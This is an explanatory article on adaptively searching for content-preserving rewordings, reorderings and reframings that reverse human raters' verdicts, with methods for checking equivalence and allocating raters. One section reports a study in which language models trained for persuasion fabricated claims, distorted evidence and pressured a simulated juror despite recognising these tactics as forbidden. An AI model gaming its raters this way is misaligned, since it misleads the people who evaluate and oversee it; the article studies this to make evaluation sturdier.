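# Adaptive search for presentations that flip human raters' verdicts

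## What the test does and how it differs from a fixed check

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge what those systems write. A rater's judgment of an item, such as "accept", "reject" or "A is better than B", is called a verdict. The companies use verdicts to train new models and to decide which model is better. Adaptive search for flipping presentations is a stress test of raters. The testers keep an item's content fixed while an optimizer or a language model varies the order, wording and framing. The optimizer or model uses the verdicts gathered so far to choose the next version to try, and the search continues until a version reverses the verdict or the budget runs out.

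As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that runs this whole procedure on human raters of text, though its parts exist separately. Psychologists have compared people's choices under prepared wordings for more than four decades, and machine-learning researchers routinely search for inputs that make AI models fail. Some effects of combining the two can be worked out with simple arithmetic, but the rest are still guesses.

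### Raters and what depends on them

Professional raters supply most of the verdicts that train popular chatbots. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies, and that Anthropic also uses human review. The OpenAI reviewers score several versions of a reply from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. Cox's later article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), cites an internal document as evidence that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

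Members of the public also rate models on the website Arena, where they put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. According to its *FAQ*, Arena analyzes the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns the results of many paired contests into one ranking. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

In training, raters' verdicts affect the chatbot through a second model, called a reward model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual arrangement, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers commonly reduce this to a binary choice and train the reward model to predict which answer raters would prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly,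 so any quirk the raters share becomes part of the target. Lambert lists several known biases, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting habits and answers that open well, and warns that such biases pass easily into the final model. Arena has also trained a reward model on millions of its visitors' votes, and uses it to score new outputs where human voting is too slow.

AI judges have taken over much of the work of rating, but showing that an AI judge is any good still requires human verdicts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a statistical procedure for justifying the replacement of human raters with an AI judge, using a modest set of examples that people have annotated.

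### One item, two presentations

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to repair a twelve-year-old car with a broken gearbox. The reply contains three facts and a recommendation:

- the repair costs $1,500;
- of 100 such repairs, 80 last at least two years;
- a comparable used car costs $4,000;
- the user should repair the car.

A rater either accepts the reply as sound advice or rejects it. The facts and the recommendation are the fixed content, which every version must keep. A presentation, or version, is one way of ordering, wording and framing that content. Version A might open with the recommendation and give the repair record as 80 of 100 repairs lasting at least two years. Version B might open with the $1,500, give the same record as 20 of 100 repairs failing within two years, and end with the recommendation.

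An individual flip occurs when one rater accepts version A and rejects version B. A group flip occurs when most of a pool of raters accept A and most reject B. The number of individual changes doesn't by itself determine whether the group flips. Suppose 60 of 100 raters accept version A. If 25 of them reject version B and 25 of the other 40 accept it, version B also gets 60 acceptances, so there is no group flip even though half the raters changed their verdicts. But in a pool that splits 51 to 49, the majority reverses if just two people on the larger side change their verdicts.

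### Why presentation alone should not decide

The car is the same in versions A and B, so a rater with a settled view of the advice has no reason to treat them differently. Decision theorists call the requirement to treat them alike invariance, or description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), state it as "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They compared it with other principles behind the standard theory of rational choice, such as transitivity (whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z). Theorists had been willing to give up some of those principles to fit the way people actually choose, but all of them kept invariance. In the paper, two descriptions count as the same problem if the decision maker, on reflection, would see them that way.

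People still violate the principle. In the standard demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman told 152 students that a disease would probably kill 600 people and offered them two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Of these students, 72% chose the sure option. Another 155 students read the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so the sure option meant that 400 people would die. Only 22% of them chose it.

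That is a large group flip, but no individual flip was observed because nobody answered both versions. If the two groups were alike, between 50% (72 minus 22) and 94% of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording.

The 1986 paper also reports a strong effect that didn't change the majority's choice. Respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share preferring radiation rose from 18% when the statistics were given as survival rates to 44% when the same statistics were given as death rates, but a majority chose surgery both times. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients, so hiring experts may not solve the problem.

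Tversky and Kahneman attribute the failures partly to people not recoding options and outcomes into a common form, as listeners do effortlessly with active and passive sentences. If that is right, plain paraphrase may change verdicts less than restating gains as losses.

One objection to applying this to raters is that someone judging how helpful a reply is may properly care about order and wording, because a reply that makes its recommendation hard to find is worse. Verdicts should stay the same across presentations only when the question is about content, such as whether the advice is sound, the argument holds, or the act in a moral case is permissible. For the gearbox item, the rater's instructions would have to specify that the question is about content.

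### The fixed invariance check

The obvious way to test raters is to write several versions in advance, collect verdicts on all of them and compare. This is a fixed invariance check. Let $a(v)$ be the share of a rater pool that accepts version $v$, and let $v_0$ be the original version. With $k$ prepared alternatives, the check estimates the average change in acceptance:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left|a(v_i) - a(v_0)\right|$$

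Paired comparisons allow a simpler measure, which *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in AI replies, calls swap error. Testers swap the positions of two answers and count the verdicts that don't switch sides with them. A judge who preferred the left-hand answer should prefer the right-hand one after the swap.

A good recent example of the method tests AI judges rather than people. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, collected 702,000 judgments on 9,000 items from three models that return a choice or a score with no written explanation. They varied the order of the texts, the labels and the wording of the question, but not the texts themselves. They also sent every item four more times unchanged. One model, Clef Flash, reversed its choice on 2.65% of these identical repeats when it compared summaries.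 When the researchers asked it to pick the worse summary instead of the better one, its agreement with human preferences fell by 23.36 percentage points. Without the repeats, a reader could not tell how much of the change came from the question.

Perplexity Decider, another of the models, changed its pick on 40.40% of joke pairs when the researchers switched which joke carried the label saying that 80% of earlier readers preferred it. This switch is not a change of presentation as defined here, because a claim about earlier readers adds information, even if it is irrelevant. Adding such a claim to the gearbox reply would make it a different item.

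The control matters more with people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged identical pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same side in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Some of this is honest wavering between close options, but some ratings may be careless or deliberately wrong. One contractor told Cox of choosing at random, or of choosing the worst answer on purpose. Any effect of presentation has to exceed the retest rate, which is how often a rater changes verdict when shown the same presentation again.

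Fixed checks can be run on human raters at moderate cost. For *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), 120 online participants gave 2,400 judgments on 240 versions of 40 claims.

An average can still hide large effects. The formula above uses absolute values because signed changes cancel, but even the average absolute change shrinks when strong versions are averaged with many weak ones. *Say It Another Way* (2025) shows this in language models. Changing the grammatical voice of test questions lowered accuracy by 7.34% on items about disability and raised it by 3.1% on items about sexual orientation. Under paraphrases of mixed and unknown types, the changes were a loss of 3.49% and a gain of 0.22%.

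### The adaptive search

In an adaptive search, the testers use the verdicts on each batch of versions to choose the next, instead of settling the full list beforehand. With the gearbox item, they might start with eight versions that differ in order and in the framing of the repair statistic, and show each to a small group of raters. If acceptance drops furthest when the failure figure comes first, a language model writes a new batch in which every version opens with that figure and only the wording varies. The testers collect verdicts on these, keep the versions with the lowest acceptance, and repeat the process. They can also choose batches by a more formal rule, such as a bandit algorithm, which shifts trials towards the formats that have done best so far. A surrogate rater, a model that predicts human verdicts, can replace people in most of the rounds.

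The search has a different target from the fixed check. Let $V$ be the set of all allowed versions. The quantity of interest is the largest change anywhere in that set:

$$D^{*} = \max_{v \in V} \left|a(v) - a(v_0)\right|$$

No one can compute this directly, because $V$ is too large to try out. A search visits some subset $T$ of the allowed versions, and the largest change within $T$ cannot exceed the largest change within $V$:

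$$D_T = \max_{v \in T} \left|a(v) - a(v_0)\right| \le D^{*}$$

So every search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed this for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They separate the expected loss over typical inputs from the worst loss near a given input, and they use "obscurity" to mean the gap between the true worst case and the worst case a particular search finds. The gap can be large. One defended classifier kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation, but a stronger search brought the same classifier's accuracy down to zero.

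The inequality holds for the true acceptance rates, but testers see only estimates from small groups of human raters. The version with the most extreme estimate is likely to owe part of its lead to luck. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. A raw search result can therefore exceed $D^{*}$, and it becomes a usable lower bound only after a confirmation sample of raters who took no part in the search has judged the selected version.

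### How easily a fixed check misses

The gearbox reply takes ten seconds to read and has four sentences, which can be arranged in 24 orders. If each sentence has five acceptable wordings, there are 625 combinations per order. The repair statistic can also be stated as successes or as failures, which brings the total to 30,000 versions. A few of the orders would read oddly, but most would be acceptable.

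Suppose that 70% of raters accept the original. In 99% of the versions, acceptance moves by one percentage point, and in the remaining 1% it falls by 25 points, to 45%. Those 300 versions produce a group flip. The average change over all 30,000 versions is 1.24 points, which most people would take as a sign that there is no problem.

A fixed check with 20 versions drawn at random would probably not meet any of the 300. Each draw has a 0.99 chance of missing them, so all 20 miss with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. In general, if a share $p$ of the allowed versions flips the verdict, $n$ random draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$:

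| Share of versions that flip | 20 drawn | 100 drawn | 300 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

If 1% of an item's versions flip the verdict, the testers need 299 versions of that item to have a 95% chance of catching at least one flip. Each version needs enough raters to measure its acceptance rate.

Researchers usually pick wordings they expect to matter rather than drawing versions at random, and with good judgment they will beat these odds. It is unclear how much judgment helps. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that the worst paraphrase of a prompt for a language model is hard to identify in advance. The best predictor it found, semantic distance from the original prompt, had a correlation of only 0.36 with the drop in performance. An adaptive search gets round this difficulty by learning from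 the verdicts as they come in, provided that the flipping versions resemble one another, as they would if the failure figure caused most of the flips. Each partial success then helps to find the next. If the flipping versions have no pattern, the search does no better than the random draws in the table.

### When the rare version matters

If presentations reach raters more or less by chance, a flip that occurs in 1% of versions affects about 1% of verdicts. Even then, rare events can appear at high volume. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a test set of hundreds or thousands of queries can miss behaviour that appears once a model handles billions.

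The answer fails when something selects presentations for their effect on the verdict, as training on human approval does. The system need not intend to mislead anyone. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) observes that a system trained on human answers may have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best. If raters accept weak advice whenever it opens in a certain way, training will favour that opening, and the 1% of possible versions that open that way may become most of the versions raters see. Unlike the test, a model in training can change the facts as well as the wording.

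The difference between the two kinds of test is well documented for AI models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive testing to defeat 12 published defences, although the original evaluations had found near-zero attack success for most of them. It is unknown whether human raters would show a similar gap. People tire, remember earlier items and grow suspicious, and a tester cannot query them millions of times.

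A fixed check is better for comparisons, because anyone can show the same 20 versions to another pool of raters, or to the same pool after a training course, and compare the two rates. Search results can't be compared this way. They depend on the optimizer, the budget and some luck, so a pool that looks more robust may only have faced a weaker search. But a search can produce an actual version that flips the verdict, which gives some idea of what an optimizing adversary could find. A 2022 proposal to optimize AI against human judges, in order to make the judges harder to fool, is based on the same idea. For the gearbox item, the fixed check would show an average shift of about one point, while a successful search would produce a reply that most raters reject even though every fact is intact.

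## Deciding which versions count as the same content

Before a search starts, the testers have to decide which versions belong in the allowed set $V$. If the rules are too loose, some versions will change the facts, and raters who notice and correctly change their verdicts will look unreliable. Rules that are too strict will make raters look steady only because the search had almost nothing to try. The decision is easiest for changes of order, harder for wording and hardest for framing.

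### Reordering

A short program can confirm that reordering keeps every word, but a new order can change the meaning. Readers tend to assume that events happened in the order they are written, so "the manager resigned and the fund collapsed" means something different from "the fund collapsed and the manager resigned". A sentence that opens with "therefore" or "this" depends on the sentence before it, and moving it can break an argument. The gearbox reply has no connecting words, so nearly all of its 24 orders keep the content. A moral case told as a sequence of events might have only one or two usable orders.

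### Paraphrase

A paraphrase preserves meaning only approximately, and changing even a single letter can alter it. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 one-sentence moral scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words. They had 374 people rate either the originals or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Working to release wrongfully convicted prisoners scored 2.6 on average, but −1.35 when "wrongfully" was replaced with "rightfully". Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" scored −2.94, while doing so "to shave him" scored 0.48. The average shift was 2.20 points (language models' ratings shifted much less), and in eight of the 30 scenarios the mean rating crossed the midpoint of the scale.

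None of these is a flip, because people read a different case and were right to judge it differently. Each rewritten scenario is a new item, and treating it as a version of the old one would mean counting good judgment as a fault.

Many of these changes would probably have passed a test of textual similarity, since so few words differ. Researchers often use such tests anyway. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), paraphrased instructions for AI judges averaged 0.93 on a common similarity score, well above the usual threshold of 0.80. Three people also rated whether each pair of instructions called for the same task. Their ratings agreed substantially (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), which is better evidence than the similarity score.

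A search's success rate can depend heavily on how strictly it checks that meaning is preserved. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that swap synonyms until a text classifier makes a mistake. One had turned a film reviewer's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When people rated how well the changes preserved meaning on a scale from one to five, the two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the paper's proposed pass mark of 4. The researchers advise against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes to sentences that differ by a few crucial words. When they tightened one program's limits to match human judgments of meaning and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

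### Framing and true but slanted accounts

*Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* distinguishes equivalence framing, which describes the same facts from another angle, from emphasis framing, which stresses some true aspects of a topic over others. Emphasis framing can easily change the content. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called FRAGILE to test whether language models change their decisions when only the framing changes. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". They regard the underlying facts as the same, but a reader of the second version never learns that the ideology is harmful, which is the main argument for removing the post.

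Even an account that keeps every fact can be slanted. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave language models 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model wrote a neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The researchers compared the two on five points:

- which facts appear;
- how much of the text each side gets;
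- which side comes first;
- whether the numbers survive;
- whether the wording flatters one side.

Across 12 model configurations, the goal hardly affected which facts appeared. The largest net change for any model was about one fact in every eleven summaries. Order and wording shifted in the institution's favour in all 12. A typical change is writing "just $8,900" for a cost of $8,900, which leaves the number intact.

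A check for missing facts would pass most of these slanted summaries, so testers also need other rules. In a test with fixed content, every version should match the original on facts and numbers but can present them in any order. The rules have to limit how much a version can change the share of text given to each topic and the use of flattering words.

### Information leakage

Even equivalence framing can change what a listener learns, according to *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006). Two frames are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other, as with the two repair figures. They are information equivalent only if the speaker's choice between them gives the listener no relevant information, and many logically equivalent frames fail this condition.

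The argument starts from experiments on how people choose their words, which McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) review in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. People are more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full. Participants were more likely to report a research team's record as a number of successes if they had read about a strong team than a weak one. Listeners pick up on these habits. In one experiment, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one and then had to put "a half-empty cup" on the edge of the table. They tended to choose the cup that had been full.

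If the choice of frame carries evidence, a careful rater should use it. Suppose a rater doesn't know whether 80% is a good record for gearbox repairs and thinks good and poor equally likely. Suppose also that advisers who think the record good quote the success figure 70% of the time, and advisers who think it poor quote it 40% of the time. After reading the success figure, the rater should put the probability of a good record at

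$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.64$$

For a rater who has read the failure figure, the same calculation with 0.3 and 0.6 gives 0.33. A rater who accepts the advice only if the record is probably good will accept one version and reject the other, and neither verdict will be a mistake.

Inferences like this can produce a framing effect on their own. In a 2017 experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, people valued a basketball player more highly if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". A second group saw one of these frames and guessed how well a typical player shoots. A third group saw both halves of the player's record, together with a guess from someone in the second group. They valued the player more highly when that person had seen the "made" frame. Philosophers disagree about whether this extra information is part of what the sentence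 means or only something the speaker suggests, a question Fisher (2020) considers in *Meaning and framing*. If it is part of the meaning, the two repair figures are not the same content.

The main reply is that the calculation works only if somebody who knows about gearboxes chose the frame. When an experimenter assigns frames at random, the 0.7 and the 0.4 become equal, and the rater should stay at 0.5 whichever figure appears. McKenzie and colleagues accept that random assignment makes frames uninformative. An adaptive search picks frames for their effect on verdicts, so its choice also gives the rater no information about gearboxes. Similarly, a chatbot trained on raters' approval may choose the success figure because raters like it. Responding to the frame can therefore be sensible in ordinary conversation and still be a habit that training could exploit.

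People discount frames from speakers they have reason to distrust. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 people. Framing effects shrank consistently when the speaker and the listener were competitors, but only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose the frame. Telling raters that a computer picked the wording may therefore not stop them from drawing inferences from it.

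Tversky and Kahneman let the decision maker judge whether two versions are equivalent, and they believed that people who show framing effects wish they didn't. McKenzie and colleagues note that the two offered only anecdotes for this belief and that later data are mixed. Among people who answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said that both versions deserved the same answer. In a newer experiment, a doctor could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. Just over half of participants thought that being influenced by the doctor's choice of description was in a patient's interest, and hearing arguments on either side made no significant difference. Testers who ask raters which frames are equivalent should expect them to disagree.

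The disease problem also has a simpler flaw. It says that the sure option will save 200 people but leaves readers to infer what happens to the other 400, while it states both outcomes of the risky option. According to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, supplying the missing half radically changes the framing effect, and in a 1995 experiment by Kühberger the effect disappeared. McKenzie and colleagues are not sure that leakage explains this problem, because both options get the same frame. They suggest that many people have no settled preference between the two programmes, just as someone who values a hat at between $10 and $20 has no settled preference between the hat and $15. If so, neither choice is an error.

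For the gearbox item, testers could run two searches. In the first, a version may use either repair figure. In the second, every version must give both figures and the typical record for comparable repairs, which leaves a rater much less to infer. If a flip appears only in the first search, leakage is a likely explanation.

### A checking procedure

The testers should begin by listing the propositions that every version must contain. The gearbox item has four. They then write down what a version may not do. For this item the rules might be:

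- Every fact on the list appears, with its number and its degree of certainty, so "could" may not become "will".
- No other fact appears, and no source, endorsement or report of what other people think.
- No word grades a fact, as "just" or "a full" would.
- The recommendation stays as strong as it was.
- No fact takes up more than one and a half times its original length.

The next step is an automatic check for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The new version adds nothing if the original entails it, and leaves nothing out if it entails the original. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes such a check for paraphrased questions. Two AI judges had to agree that a paraphrase expressed the same question as the original, and an entailment model then had to score it above 0.75 in both directions. A different model had written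 the paraphrases.

Automatic entailment checks are little help with wording like "just $1,500", because the price is the same. AI judges are themselves sensitive to presentation, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports low consistency when researchers reworded the judges' instructions. It would be sensible to ask the judge the question in several wordings and reject any version that fails under one of them.

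Finally, a panel of people who are neither testers nor raters compares each surviving version with the original, side by side. The panel must not know which version the search favours or what verdicts it received. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs of questions, seeing only the original and the paraphrase. Testers can also mix the leading version with discarded ones and a few that they have spoiled on purpose. The spoiled versions show how often the panel misses a dropped fact. The panel should finish before the confirmation sample, so that nobody pays for fresh verdicts on a version that doesn't count as the same content.

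### How well automatic scores match human ones

In FRAGILE, Hwang and colleagues had an AI judge score every framed version from one to five on several criteria, including structural integrity (whether it keeps the facts) and framing purity (whether it steers attention without openly recommending an option). Three human annotators scored a sample with the same rubric.

| Kind of framing | Integrity, AI judge | Integrity, human | Purity, AI judge | Purity, human |
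|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 4.44 | 4.51 | 4.78 | 4.52 |
| Short or long time horizon | 4.95 | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.75 |
| Vivid detail | 4.92 | 4.76 | 4.95 | 4.76 |

These averages are high partly because the researchers had already discarded the failures. The pass mark on both criteria was 3, which allows one or two added or missing peripheral details for integrity and one clear instance of advocacy for purity. That may be adequate for a large benchmark, but in a search for flips the peripheral detail could be what reverses the verdict.

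The AI judge's scores differed from the human averages by about a quarter of a point, but a small difference is easy to achieve when nearly everything scores between 4 and 5. Rank correlation is a better measure of whether the judge and the annotators picked out the same weak versions. It was 0.75 for purity and 0.62 for integrity, which had the lowest correlation of the four criteria and matters most here.

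One of the examples with a perfect score is doubtful. In the original, sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that might end civilization. In the framed version, the disaster is "certain and absolute", and the sacrifice is the only way to prevent it. Anyone weighing a child's life would want to know both things, so under the rules above this version would be a new item.

### Why a search finds the gaps in the rules

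A check that catches most rule violations can still miss the few that an adaptive search will favor. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 candidates and 20 of them break a rule, perhaps by leaving out a fact. A check that catches 90% of violations lets two through, along with the 980 legitimate versions, so only 0.2% of the remaining pool is bad. But if the omission moves acceptance by 30 points and the best legitimate version moves it by 10, the two bad versions will rank first, and the search will produce more like them. Authority cues are likely to get past the check because they can be short and leave every listed fact in place. The reframed claims in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* include authoritative, consensus and prestige versions, and each would need a check for added information.

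In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues measured this kind of drift in language models using historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. One model played a prosecutor with a fixed set of evidence, and another played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The researchers then trained the prosecutor by trial and error, rewarding it almost entirely for how far that probability rose. They didn't ask for dishonest tactics.

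When the juror started at 10%, training increased the average rise in his belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more direct pressure on the juror to change his mind. Legitimate tactics such as logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from illegitimate ones.

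Instructions that defined the permitted and forbidden tactics reduced use of the forbidden ones by 6.2% and 13.8% before training, but the benefit faded as training went on. The models identified the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning, then used them in their arguments anyway. Teaching the models to recognize fabrications made them nearly perfect at recognizing them but barely improved their conduct.

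Deducting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic worked better, cutting the number of such tactics by more than half in both models. But persuasiveness grew by only about a quarter over the training run, compared with at least three quarters when only persuasion was rewarded. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics. Factual distortion, the greater danger for a test with fixed content, was harder to remove. The model that played the juror also identified the tactics to penalize, so some of the apparent improvement may be violations it missed. And since no people took part, the study can't show how human raters would respond to the same tactics.

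A penalty has another weakness in a search for versions that flip verdicts, because a large enough effect can outweigh it. The search should discard any version that breaks a rule, whatever its effect. The model that writes the versions also shouldn't check them. In the Old Bailey study, the prosecutors got worse at recognizing fabricated claims as training went on.

### One item, four candidate versions

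Suppose the original gearbox reply reads: "The repair costs $1,500. Of 100 such repairs, 80 last at least two years. A comparable used car costs $4,000. You should repair the car." A search generates four alternatives.

| Version | Text | Original entails version | Version entails original | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You should repair the car. The repair costs $1,500. A comparable used car costs $4,000. Of 100 such repairs, 80 last at least two years. | yes | yes | admit |
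| 2 | Of 100 such repairs, 20 fail within two years. The repair costs $1,500. A comparable used car costs $4,000. You should repair the car. | yes | yes | admit, marked as a change of frame |
| 3 | Of 100 such repairs, 20 fail within two years. The repair costs $1,500. You should repair the car. | yes | no | reject |
| 4 | Mechanics warn that 20 of 100 such repairs fail within two years. The repair costs $1,500. A comparable used car costs $4,000. You should repair the car. | no | yes | reject |

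Version 1 only reorders sentences that don't depend on their neighbours. Version 2 passes the entailment check in both directions, but raters may infer from the failure figure that the adviser thinks poorly of the repair. Marking Version 2 lets the testers report any flip it causes separately from flips caused by order or wording alone.

Every statement in version 3 is true, but it leaves out the price of a replacement, which is the best reason for repairing the car. A rater who accepts the original and rejects this version has therefore probably read both carefully.

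Version 4 contains every fact on the list and would pass a check that looked only for omissions. But it also attributes the claim to mechanics and implies that they are worried. Without the words "Mechanics warn that", it is nearly identical to version 2. If version 4 reverses the verdict and version 2 doesn't, the warning is the likely cause.

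## Searching with live raters and what it costs

With the rules for allowed versions in place, the testers can start collecting verdicts. For the gearbox reply, the search might run as follows:

1. A language model proposes 32 versions.
2. The content checks remove any version that breaks the rules, and the model writes replacements.
3. Raters who have never seen the item judge one version each.
4. The testers work out what share of raters accepted each version.
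5. An algorithm uses these shares to decide which versions to keep and how many raters each will get next. A language model may also rewrite the best ones.
6. Any new versions go through the checks, and new raters judge the next batch.
7. The search stops when a version passes an agreed mark, when several rounds bring no improvement, or when the money runs out. Fresh raters then compare the selected version with the original.

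The testers should set the stopping rule before they begin. If they can stop whenever the results look good, they will eventually stop on a batch that looks good by chance. They should also run the content checks before any rater sees a version, because an automatic check costs almost nothing and twenty human verdicts cost about $4.

### Choosing the next version

Researchers call step 5 a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each version is a machine, and a rejection counts as a payout because most raters accept the original gearbox reply.

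The simplest method is to draw versions at random and show each to the same number of raters. Most raters will judge versions that have no effect, but every estimate is equally precise and the analysis is easy.

Thompson sampling assigns more raters to the versions that have done best so far. Suppose 12 of 20 raters have rejected version A and 8 of 20 have rejected version B. A probability curve describes the plausible values of each version's true rejection rate, which is still uncertain. If the testers began with no opinion, the curves are Beta(13, 9) for A and Beta(9, 13) for B. For the next rater, the algorithm draws one value at random from each curve and shows the version with the higher draw. It shows A about 90% of the time. After each verdict, the algorithm updates that version's curve. With paid raters working in parallel, it would usually update after a batch.

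A's lead may have been luck, and B now gets so few raters that the mistake may take a long time to correct. Li, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward*, found in simulations that Thompson sampling raises the rate of false positives and makes real differences, especially small ones, harder to detect. Their remedy is to draw a plausible rate for each of two options. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold set in advance, they give the next person an option at random. Otherwise they use Thompson sampling.

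In sequential halving, the testers split the budget equally between rounds. In each round, they show every remaining version to the same number of raters and drop the worse half, until one version is left. Thirty-two versions take five rounds. The method suits paid raters because the testers know the size of every batch in advance. But a version dropped through bad luck in the first round, when each version gets the fewest raters, is not tested again.

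A search for flips needs a version that is effective enough, not necessarily the most effective one. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (Li, Jun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this kind of goal, where the aim is strong evidence that some option beats a target. The method first divides about a third of the budget equally among all the options. It then halves the field with smaller batches and gives the rest of the budget, one observation at a time, to whichever option currently looks most likely to beat the target, including options dropped earlier. With 32 versions and 3,200 judgments, each version would start with 33 judgments, compared with 20 under ordinary halving. In simulations with 32 options, the method needed fewer observations than ordinary halving or equal allocation, and its advantage was larger when the losing options fell well short of the target. The theory assumes bell-shaped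 measurements with a known spread, so it fits yes-or-no verdicts only approximately.

All these methods choose among versions that already exist. A language model can read the best versions so far, along with their acceptance rates, and write new variations on them. In *JevAdvBench (2026)*, where the judge was an AI decision model, a single proposed rewrite flipped 13.1% of decisions, and a full search on the same questions flipped 43.2%. The gain came from a larger budget, a choice among candidates and feedback from the model, and the experiment doesn't separate the three. The search had already flipped 29.0% within 24 queries, roughly one round, so about half the gain came before a second round could build on the first.

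The search helped most with small edits to the language and with reordering the evidence, where single attempts succeeded only 0.8% and 8% of the time. Successful edits to words and characters took a median of 109 to 578 queries, depending on the method. If 20 human raters judged each query, that would be 2,180 to 11,560 judgments.

Human verdicts are also noisier. If 32 versions all had a true acceptance rate of 50% and 20 people judged each, the lowest result would be about 27% on average. A language model told to imitate that version would be copying one that scored low by chance. It would be safer to give the model the average acceptance rate of versions with and without each feature. If half of the 32 versions open with the failure figure, comparing the two halves uses 320 judgments on each side, and the standard error of the difference is 4 points, compared with 16 points between two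 single versions. This works only if a feature has much the same effect whatever else the version contains.

The language model probably shouldn't decide how many raters each version gets. *Semantic Bandits (2026)* reports that language models in bandit tasks are biased by what the options' names suggest. A model that expects the failure figure to lower acceptance might keep testing versions that contain it even after the verdicts indicate that other versions work better. Testers can avoid this by letting the model write the versions and a bandit algorithm assign the raters.

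### From prompt formats to texts for people

Bandit search over equivalent formats began with language models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied format changes such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. They handwrote a grammar that generates only formats with the same meaning. Some changes had large effects. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised a model's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

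FormatSpread estimates the gap between the best and worst formats. It uses Thompson sampling to search for the best format with half its budget, then for the worst with the other half, starting from the results of the first search. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, its estimate was within 1 percentage point of the true gap. Dividing the evaluations equally among the formats came within 4 points. Another adaptive method, which picks the format with the highest optimistic estimate, came only within 11, so an adaptive method can do worse than equal allocation.

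Searching for both high and low acceptance makes sense if the testers want to know whether any two versions lead to opposite verdicts. If they already have an original that 70% of raters accept, they need to search only for low acceptance and can spend the whole budget on that.

Sclar and colleagues also tested whether successive small changes to a format move accuracy in a consistent direction. They made one change, then another, and recorded accuracy at each stage. Accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as chance alone would produce. A search that keeps making small changes to the best format so far would therefore gain little. It is unknown whether people respond to wording as erratically. If they do, rewriting the best versions will work no better than writing new ones from scratch. Testers could check this early by comparing rewritten and new versions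 in the same round.

FormatSpread has two advantages that a search on raters lacks. Each format applies to hundreds of questions, and a model can answer the same question in 320 formats without one answer affecting the next. Running 40,000 evaluations of GPT-3.5 also cost less than $10 per task on average, whereas 40,000 human judgments at 20 cents each would cost $8,000.

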